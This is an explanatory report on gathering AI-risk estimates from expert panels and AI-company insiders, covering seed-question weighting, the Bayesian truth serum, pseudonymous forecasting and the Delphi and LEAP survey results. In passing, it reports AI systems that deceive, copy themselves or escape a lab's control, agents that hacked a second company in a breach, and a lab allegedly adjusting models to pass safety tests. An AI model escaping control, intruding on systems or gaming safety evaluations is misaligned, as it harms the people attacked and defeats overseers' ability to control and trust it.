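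Clemen, an early critic, tested the weights in 2008 by leaving out one seed question at a time, setting the weights with the remaining questions, and scoring the weighted combination on the one left out. The weighted combination did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the analysis to 40.

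Cooke replied that this test is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. If the coin lands heads and tails equally often, the two experts get equal weight and their combined estimate is correctly 50%. If an analyst removes one tails result, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The test then scores this combination on the missing tails result. The reverse happens when the analyst removes a heads result.

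Cooke's objection is convincing, but he invented the method and helped produce much of the evidence for it. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani ran a larger test on 62 studies, using every possible split of the seed questions, and weighting did better in 45 of them. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke said that adding the most recent studies and using the 80% split had raised the share of studies in which weighting did better to 84%.

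Cooke (2022) points out in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten seed questions, the usual number, can reveal only very large differences between experts. Such differences are common, though. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Seed questions may therefore be more useful for identifying experts whose ranges are unreliable than for ranking the good ones.

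### Publishing answers without names

Studies that use the classical model usually publish the experts' names and qualifications, along with each expert's answers and scores, but don't reveal which answers belong to whom. A reader can recalculate the weight of "Expert 4" without learning who Expert 4 was. The analysts keep the key that links names to codes so that reviewers can check the full record.

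The study's client can also get the key. If a client asked which expert gave "crazy" answers, Cooke and Goossens say they would advise the client to think about whether they really want to know, but would tell them if they insisted, because "you own the data". An AI company that paid for a study of its own risks could therefore find out which employee had given the highest estimate. To protect employees, the organiser would need a contract, in place before anyone answered a question, that denied the client access to the key.

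Even if the key stays secret, a company that sees its employees on the published list might identify their answers. If seven of eight experts give wide ranges for the test score of the company's unreleased model and one gives a narrow, accurate range, the company can guess that the narrow range came from its employee.

### From seed questions to AI catastrophe

Critics of the classical model often object that doing well on seed questions doesn't prove that an expert will do well on the questions that matter. Cooke usually replies by asking whether they would give equal weight to two experts if one had been accurate on the seed questions and the other wildly overconfident. This is a good reason to be wary of the overconfident expert, but it doesn't show how far the accurate expert's skill extends beyond the seed questions.

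Researchers can occasionally check experts' predictions against what happened. In a Dutch study of property investment, experts answered seed questions about office rents in large cities and also predicted the rents of a firm's own buildings. The firm knew the actual rents a year later. Over both sets of questions, the weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the simple average, although the simple average's middle values were slightly closer to the truth. However, predicting one kind of rent is very similar to predicting another, whereas experts have nothing so similar to AI catastrophe to practise on.

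The best evidence on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting on many subjects. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, so the institute could score the forecasts on those questions.

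Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
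| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four AI questions, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Using only the AI questions as seed questions would therefore give the experts more weight, while using all 38 would give little reason to favour either group. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the experts were also more pessimistic about the long-term threat from AI, so favouring them would raise the panel's risk estimate. But the four AI results all reflect the same few years of rapid progress, which makes them closer to one test than four. Being right about how quickly AI improves also doesn't guarantee being right about how dangerous it is.

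Among individual participants, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have settled the disagreement. This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions, since nobody yet knows who was right about those. The short-term questions also may not have been a very demanding test. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

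Rare events are a weak test of forecasters, even over a decade. Five companies would be only about 2.8 times as likely to go ten years without an accident if each had a yearly risk of 1% rather than 3%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends scoring forecasters on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but describes extending such methods to long-term questions as an open problem.

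### Honest seeds and costly answers

Employees usually have no reason to answer a seed question dishonestly. Someone could answer ten of them as well as they can, earn a large weight and then understate the risk their company creates. Suppose an insider has 80% of the weight on a panel of three and believes the risk is 8% but says 2%. If the other two say 10%, the weighted average is 3.6%, while the simple average is 7.3%. The weighting gives the most influence to the best-informed panellist, even though that person's answer is dishonest.

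Cooke said in the 2021 interview that experts could in theory manipulate the system, but that the manipulation would be easy to spot. In all the studies he had worked on, he and his colleagues had suspected only one expert of letting business interests shape the answers. Most of those experts probably had less money at stake than an AI company employee with shares. Manipulation may also be easier to spot in answers that analysts can later check than in estimates of catastrophic risk.

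An organiser could look for dishonesty by mixing seed questions that are awkward for the company, such as how many security incidents it will disclose next quarter, with neutral ones, such as how well a competitor's next model will do on a benchmark. If an employee's median estimates were unbiased, at least eight of ten true figures would be above them only about 5% of the time. An employee whose estimates were too low this often on the awkward questions, but not on the neutral ones, would deserve a closer look, though they might sincerely have too much faith in the company.

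### The Bayesian truth serum

Some questions have no answer that an organiser can look up, such as whether an employee privately thinks a model is unsafe. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, published a scoring rule in the journal *Science* that can reward honest answers to such questions. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a question and predict what share of the group will give each possible answer. They then get two scores:

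**answer score = ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)**

**prediction score = the sum over all answers of actual share × ln(own predicted share ÷ actual share)**

The average in the first formula is a geometric mean. People get a high answer score if their answer is more common than the group predicted. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less. The total is the answer score plus the prediction score, which the organiser can first multiply by a constant.

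This rewards honesty because people's own experience is evidence about everyone else's. Suppose employees of a large company all start out thinking that either 10% or 50% of staff have seen a manager ignore a safety warning, with both equally likely. An employee who has seen it happen should now think the 50% figure is more likely, and predict that 43% will say "yes". One who hasn't seen it should predict 24%.

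If the true share is 50% and everyone is honest, the average predicted share for "yes" is 32.4%. "Yes" then scores ln(0.5 ÷ 0.324), or 0.43, and "no" scores −0.27. If the true share is 10%, "yes" scores −0.95 and "no" scores 0.20. Employees don't know which share is true, but they can use their own experience to work out the average score they should expect:

| Employee | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
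|---|---|---|
| Has seen a manager ignore a warning | +0.20 | −0.19 |
| Has not | −0.45 | +0.03 |

Both kinds of employee do best by telling the truth, as long as they expect everyone else to do the same. Prelec's proof also assumes many respondents who share the same starting beliefs, as the employees in this example do.

All these assumptions would be less realistic for a team of eight colleagues. Each person's answer would change the group's result by 12.5 percentage points, so one mistake could change everyone's score. People who worked on the same project also know a lot about one another's experiences. If only one of them has seen an alarming test result, that person knows that few colleagues share their concern. Answering "yes" may then get them a lower score than "no", so the truth serum can fail to reward honesty from the person an assessor most needs to hear from.

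Colleagues could also agree on what to say. If the organiser counts the two scores equally, the group's total scores add up to zero. If everyone on a team agreed to answer "no" and to predict that everyone else would too, each would score zero, which is also the average for an honest team. Hiding the truth would therefore not lower their average score, and it might protect shares worth far more than any payment from the organiser.

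Predicting other people's answers well doesn't make someone right about the subject, either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of conscious computers, asked experts to predict how others in their field would respond. The accuracy of their predictions was largely unrelated to their own views. The truth serum doesn't reward accuracy about the world, so an employee with a sincere but mistaken belief can still get a high score.

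John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a 2012 survey on questionable research practices. More than 2,000 academic psychologists in the US answered anonymously. The researchers promised to donate to charity on behalf of each respondent. They told a randomly chosen group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by Prelec's method, and told the others only that there would be a donation.

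| Practice | Admitted it without the truth serum | Admitted it with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The truth serum made little difference to the most commonly admitted practice, perhaps because few psychologists were ashamed of it. The share who admitted falsifying data almost tripled, but that result depends on a few dozen people at most. There were also no records to check the answers against, and the dice experiments with the crosswise model showed that a method can increase confessions by producing false ones. Most respondents probably didn't work through the formula, so they may have been more truthful because they thought the researchers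 could detect lies.

Randomised response hides people's true answers from the organiser, but the truth serum requires someone to score each person's answers. Paying people personally would also require the organiser to know where to send the money, which donating to charity avoided. An insider might reasonably prefer earning a donation to having a payment from a risk study appear in their bank account.

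### Building a record under a pseudonym

An unnamed expert can build a reputation for accuracy by forecasting under the same pseudonym for several years. The organiser publishes each forecast with a date, then scores it when the answer is known. If the expert later estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe, readers can look up the pseudonym's scores on earlier questions. The Philadelphia Fed's economic survey similarly publishes forecasts under code numbers.

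An expert must answer many questions to build a convincing record of accuracy. Suppose an expert is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, and a typical forecaster is right about 60%. The expert would need to answer about 140 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that they are better than the typical forecaster at the usual 5% significance level. At two questions a week, that would take well over a year. Probability forecasts contain more information than yes-or-no answers and might shorten the process, but a company employee would still have to do months of unpaid or poorly paid work.

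Someone has to make sure each person uses only one pseudonym. Otherwise, an impostor could open 100 accounts, using each one to guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions at random. There is about a 66% chance that at least one account would get nine or more right. The impostor could then present that account as an expert's and abandon the rest. Employees who forecast badly could also start again under a new pseudonym, so readers would see only the records people had chosen to keep.

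The key-holder therefore has to know who each expert is. They would check each person's identity and employer once, record any financial interests and issue a single pseudonym. The key-holder could then tell readers that a forecaster works on safety at a large AI developer and owns shares in it, without naming the person or the company.

Whoever holds the key linking pseudonyms to names shouldn't work for an AI company or for the assessment's funder, because either might want to know who gave an unwelcome answer. The analysts who calculate the scores don't need the names, so they shouldn't have the key either. A university or professional body would be a better choice, provided it could resist pressure from companies and had a plan for dealing with a subpoena. Participants should know in advance who can ask it to use the key and for what reasons, such as a suspicion that two pseudonyms belong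 to the same person.

A pseudonym protects a forecaster less as their record grows. A forecaster who is unusually accurate about one company's models probably works there. If they also stop forecasting for the same three weeks that one employee is on holiday, that employee's manager may be able to identify them. The organiser can reduce this risk by delaying publication and releasing forecasts in batches.

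The key-holder could destroy the key when the study ends, so that no court or employer could obtain it later. But reviewers could not then confirm that the forecasters were real employees, and the forecasters could no longer prove that their records belonged to them.

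## What have structured expert panels on AI risk found, and how much lab knowledge did they use?

Researchers have run several structured panels on AI risk and AI progress. These panels usually kept individual answers private, but they included few employees of frontier AI companies, and their published designs gave those employees no protected way to contribute confidential evidence. The results therefore mostly reflect how well-informed people interpret public information.

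### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Between rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's answers, other people's comments without names, and summaries of the comments. Of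 the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something harder to measure, such as democracy or privacy. On average, panellists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if nothing changed. The table shows the five risks they expected to be most severe.

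| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or countries releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another.

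The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the risks are. A few very high answers can also pull an average up, and Saeri and colleagues found that panellists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

The researchers warn against combining the individual risks into an overall probability, because the panel never estimated the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, one cyberattack could count under both of the first two risks in the table. Eighteen independent risks, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one, but that figure would not hold if the risks were correlated.

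The definitions are much more precise than those Sackman criticised in early Delphi studies, but panellists still had to fill some gaps. A loss of $50 billion fell between the top two levels of harm. One expert asked whether "harm" meant all the damage linked to AI, or only the extra damage compared with a world without it. The two readings could give very different answers for a risk such as biased medical software, which may replace a biased human process.

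The paper also doesn't report how far the estimates moved between rounds, so readers can't tell whether panellists were already close to 21.5% in September or moved towards it after seeing one another's answers. Others may be able to work this out from the data, which the researchers have put online.

### Nine people from frontier companies

Of the 227 panellists whose type of employer is listed, only nine (4%) said they worked for a frontier AI company. Another 30 worked for other companies, 102 for universities and 12 for governments. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists risk specialists from banks and other large companies, staff of government AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers among the panellists, but no frontier company staff.

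The study had so many panellists that its nine insiders could hardly have changed the averages, whether by answering dishonestly or by drawing honestly on what they knew. Suppose that all nine were among the 120 panellists who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If each had understated the risk by 20 percentage points, the average would have fallen by only 1.5 points. It would have risen by the same amount if all nine had seen alarming unpublished test results and raised their estimates by 20 points.

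An insider might have had more influence through written comments, which other panellists could read between rounds. But describing an unpublished test in a comment would have revealed it to people at other organisations, and the researchers later published excerpts from the comments. One panellist, discussing AI systems that create their own goals, guessed that some might exist "in private servers or private testing" at big AI labs. An employee of one of those labs might have known whether this was true, but could not safely have said so.

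### Whether anonymity removed conflicts of interest

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argue, only partly convincingly, that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only combined results limited the influence of those interests.

Anonymity can protect employees from a manager's reaction, but it doesn't remove their financial interest as shareholders. It may even make misleading answers easier to give, because nobody can connect an answer with the person who benefits from it. Combining dozens of answers dilutes one person's bias, but not a bias that many panellists share.

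The most common vested interest on this panel probably came from working on AI risk rather than from owning company shares. Almost all the panellists had worked on the subject for at least two years, and their funding and careers may depend partly on other people taking it seriously. About 40% of the panel came through a public self-nomination form or outreach to professional networks, and the researchers note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The panellists didn't necessarily exaggerate, since people may choose to work on a risk because they have good reason to think it is large.

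The study's anonymity also had limits. The paper lists more than 180 authors, many of them panellists, and its acknowledgements name more than 50 other participants. An employer could therefore learn that an employee took part, though not what they answered. The survey software filled in people's earlier answers in later rounds, so it must have linked each person's answers across rounds. The answers were anonymous to other panellists and the public, but the organisers could probably identify who gave them.

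Saeri and colleagues could have tested their claim by asking panellists about their financial interests and comparing the answers of those with and without a stake in AI companies. They say instead that no author with a competing interest helped to design the study or analyse the results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, and two of its employees are among the authors. The researchers say the bank did not influence the data or how they interpreted it.

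### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month and scores their forecasts as the answers become known. The institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists don't revise their answers after seeing the group's, so LEAP isn't a Delphi study. Experts receive about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy, though these are small compared with the value of some lab employees' shares.

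At launch, 76 of the experts (22%) worked in the AI industry, but only 20 (6%) worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The organisers know who the panellists are, because they check affiliations and track each person's forecasts, but they publish results by group. They give panellists historical data and other background for each question, and the published design has no separate procedure for confidential evidence.

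Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving the lab staff's answers more weight, which raised their share to 16%, and found that the main results barely changed.

Weighting can correct for having too few lab employees on a panel, but not for differences between the employees who took part and those who refused. For example, a lab's lawyers might discourage everyone who works on dangerous capabilities from joining, and only product engineers might accept. Counting each engineer twice would bring the lab's share of the panel up to the right level, but it would not add what the missing staff knew.

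The first results also suggest that the panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% forecast for 2030. The test was small, however, as a reader pointed out that this score meant solving just five of 15 problems.

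If industry panellists had useful inside knowledge, they should have done better on questions like this one. The institute's summary doesn't give their forecasts separately, so readers can't check whether they did.

### A percentage of people, or a probability?

One of LEAP's main findings about AI progress involved a wording error. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

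The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress is only 10% likely. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the expert still expects 15% of the panel to say that it did. The expert's average forecast is then:

**(0.10 × 90%) + (0.90 × 15%) = 22.5%**

An expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance could therefore honestly answer 23%. Some panellists probably missed the distinction and gave their own probability, so nobody can work out what the panel believed from the average. The institute corrected its wording after readers noticed the problem.

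The organisers sensibly asked experts to forecast the panel's answer because such forecasts can be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count how many panellists say it was and compare the forecasts with that number. These forecasts may be a poor guide to what the experts themselves think, so an organiser could also ask for each expert's own probability.

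### Catastrophes of different sizes

LEAP panellists forecast catastrophic risks in a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, which the institute summarised in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They considered a global catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on how quickly AI improved by 2030:

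| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, though from a very low starting point. Experts also put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The published summary gives no separate figures for industry employees.

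Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

A newspaper could take 21.5% from the Delphi study, 62% from LEAP's question about smaller disasters and 1% from its question about global catastrophe, and report that experts wildly disagree. But the three figures describe different events:

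| Estimate | Deaths needed | Or damage needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities: 21.5% | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion, or comparable harm to society | Late 2030 |
| LEAP, smaller disaster: 62% | At least 50 | $100 billion | End of 2050 |
| LEAP, global catastrophe with rapid progress: 1% | More than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million | None | 2030 |

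A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study and as LEAP's smaller disaster, but would fall far short of LEAP's global catastrophe. The Delphi figure is also an average, while the LEAP figures are medians, which a few extreme answers affect much less.

The smaller disaster allows a fairer comparison. Experts thought that if it happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying 62% by one-quarter gives about 16%, which is a rough estimate because medians don't combine exactly. That is below the Delphi panel's figures for each of the four highest risks in its table, so the Delphi panel seems more pessimistic, even though its threshold required many more deaths. Part of the difference may come from how people counted financial losses. At least one Delphi panellist added up losses from many separate decisions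 by biased software, whereas LEAP asked about a single event.

Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with public forecasting platforms to "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, because an estimate of 2% would count as agreeing with one of 20%.

Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on small details in a definition. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

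### Do AI company employees judge differently?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing company employees with other groups. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey, which took eight hours on average, asked about the US economy, so it provides only indirect evidence about how employees judge the risk of a catastrophe.

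The researchers combined the company employees and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts" for most of their results. The groups gave almost identical forecasts of economic growth for 2030, but differed more over the five years leading up to 2050:

| Median forecast of yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
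| If AI progress is rapid by 2030 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

AI experts expected more economic growth than economists did if AI progress was rapid, but were gloomier about who would benefit. They forecast 8% unemployment in 2050, against the economists' 6%. They also expected workers to receive 40% of the country's income, against the economists' 45%, and a typical household to earn about $5,000 less per year than the economists predicted.

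LEAP provides some evidence that industry employees' views are not very different from those of other experts. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. Karger and colleagues similarly found that people disagreed more within groups than between them.

Three things could explain the differences that remain. Company employees may know something that others don't, such as how well an unreleased model performs. People who expect AI to change the economy may be more likely to join an AI company. Or employees may have a financial interest in making their products sound powerful.

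The economic survey doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A wish to promote AI might explain the high growth forecasts, but it fits less well with the forecasts of unemployment and lower household incomes. Half of the "AI experts" didn't work for AI companies, so their answers could have produced either pattern. Superforecasters, who didn't work in the industry, gave the same median growth forecast as the AI experts for 2030 under rapid progress (3.7%).

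A panel could tell these explanations apart by collecting a little more information. If inside knowledge is responsible, employees should be more accurate than outsiders on questions about next year's models. If selection is responsible, new recruits should already hold similar views to longer-serving colleagues. If money is responsible, employees with valuable shares should answer differently from colleagues who do similar work but own few. The last comparison would be hard to make with 27 people, and it might identify some of them.

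Both surveys may also have missed the employees who matter most. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may not include people in the industry with the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within two years may not want to spend eight hours forecasting growth in 2050.

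### Breaking a cyberattack into smaller estimates

The panels described so far mostly asked experts about a whole outcome. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, instead divided the risk into parts. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how much harm each would cause in a year:

**yearly harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack**

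Suppose that 100 groups each launch ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 15, the success rate to 3% and the cost of each success to $1.2 million, the expected harm rises to $64.8 million a year. The total more than triples even though none of the four numbers rises by more than half.

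Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overstates each of the four numbers by 25% will overstate their product by a factor of about 2.4. But giving the numbers separately lets a critic see which one looks wrong and dispute it.

The researchers used past attacks and other threat data to estimate the harm without AI, then had experts review the figures. To estimate how AI would change these figures, they used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of cybersecurity tasks for testing AI systems. Experts considered an AI system that could solve tasks of a certain difficulty, and estimated how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack, how much damage they would do and how likely each step of an attack would be to succeed. The experts also gave a range around each estimate.

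Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine kinds of attack. They essentially followed the IDEA protocol, with a facilitated discussion between two rounds of estimates.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the AI system's tasks became harder, so the panel was least reliable about the more capable systems that a company might be about to release.

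This method requires many estimates from each expert. For example, a model with ten attack steps and three other quantities, each estimated for four levels of AI ability, would need 52 estimates from every panellist, all with ranges, and covering nine kinds of attack would take 468. Panellists who are tired or short of time may copy one answer to the next, which would make their estimates look consistent without making them accurate.

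The published models don't appear to contain secret company data. Both benchmarks are public, and no frontier AI company appears among the report's author affiliations. But the design could quite easily accommodate a confidential score. Once the experts had estimated what a given score would mean for attackers, a company could enter an unreleased model's score without showing it to the panel. This would work only for dangers that the benchmark measures. A score wouldn't show whether an agent had ignored its instructions, and two models that solved every task would look equally dangerous even if one was far more capable.

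Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine models. They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, because the method is new and the estimates are very uncertain.

### Replacing panellists with language models

Because collecting so many estimates from people is slow, Murray and colleagues also had language models play experts with different personas and estimate the effects of AI across the nine kinds of attack. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

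For the attack that humans had also assessed, the language models' probability estimates were close to the human ones. Their quantity estimates differed more and were often much lower, so the models predicted less total harm. The gap grew as the tasks became harder. The models also gave more certain estimates than the humans did, especially for very capable AI systems, where there was the least evidence.

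Agreement between a language model's personas and human experts doesn't show that either group is right. The model may have learned from the same articles and reports as the experts, and would then repeat their mistakes. Ten personas of one model also don't provide ten independent judgements, because they share the same training.

Language models are even less useful for finding out what AI companies know privately. A model can draw only on its training data and whatever the organiser gives it. If asked to answer as an OpenAI engineer, it can plausibly guess what such an engineer might say, but it can't report an incident, such as a failed safety test, that the company never wrote down or disclosed.

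A company could give a language model its internal test results and incident logs, and the model might find evidence that no employee had time to read. But the company would choose which logs to provide, and might also have built the model. An outside assessor would still need a way to check that nobody had left out the worst cases.

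## What do people inside AI companies say when they are promised anonymity?

Structured panels have included few employees of frontier AI companies, but interviewers, campaigners and a US government contractor have approached these employees directly and offered to withhold their names.

### Private warnings in 2024

In March 2024, Gladstone AI published a report on the national security risks of AI, which the US State Department had commissioned. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) states that Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts for the report, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone passed on some of the employees' private concerns without naming them or their companies.

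One employee worried that their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another believed their lab couldn't stop a human-level AI system from escaping its control, although the lab thought it might build one soon. Many technical staff privately thought that their labs' security wouldn't stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing the models.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of these people expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they spoke out publicly. That concern could keep an employee quiet even if they didn't care about their shares.

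A sceptic might object that anonymous experts deserve little credence. Readers can't check their qualifications or motives, and the experts lose nothing if they are wrong. Gladstone also chose which remarks to quote, so a single quotation shows that somebody holds a view but not how common it is. If 50 of the 200 experts worked at frontier labs, and only 2% of lab employees thought their lab's containment was inadequate, Gladstone would still have had a 64% chance of meeting at least one of them.

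The interviewers presumably knew whom they were talking to, so readers have to trust Gladstone's checks rather than a complete stranger. Employees who criticise their own lab are also usually speaking against their financial interests. Some of their claims can be compared with later events. The 2024 warning about containment looks better informed since the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, in that breach. But the warning may have come from a different lab, and it concerned more capable systems.

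Anonymous insiders are more credible when they describe what they have seen at work than when they predict a catastrophe. But when their account also hides the company's name, the company can't answer it without identifying itself, and readers have reason to suspect its competitors too. This happened when Gladstone cited someone with "direct knowledge" of an unnamed lab that was allegedly adjusting its models to pass safety tests.

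### What one quiet year can show

Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, said that people at the frontier of AI had compared their work to Russian roulette, in which each harmless pull of the trigger encourages another. The absence of an AI catastrophe in 2024 is only weak evidence that they were wrong.

A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of firing. Suppose a reader starts 2024 thinking the yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 17% or 1%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 83% if the higher figure is right and 99% if the lower one is. After one such year, the reader should still give the higher figure a 46% chance of being right. If the risk stayed constant, ten such years would reduce that to 15%.

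Asking more insiders doesn't make the test stronger. If 30 employees had all put the risk of disaster in 2024 at 17%, they would have been forecasting the same event, and a year without one would be only weak evidence against their shared estimate. It would be strong evidence only against someone who had been almost certain of disaster. The risk also changes as companies build new models, so what happened in 2024 is even weaker evidence about 2026.

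### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research and might eventually design their own successors. Earlier interview studies on the subject were smaller. Owen spoke to eight researchers, and Leibowich and colleagues to five, mainly about forecasts and bottlenecks.

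Seven of the 25 participants worked for frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and non-profit organisations. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms and let participants review their quotations before publication.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up progress and so make other dangers worse. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but some doubt about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. A participant could therefore be very worried about automated research without expecting explosive growth.

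Many participants also expected companies to keep their most capable research models to themselves, both to deny competitors a useful tool and to save scarce computing power for their own research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to withhold these models and only four expected a public release.

Participants disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a major response from governments or developers. One company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everybody was obeying them. Several participants preferred rules requiring companies to report more about their internal work.

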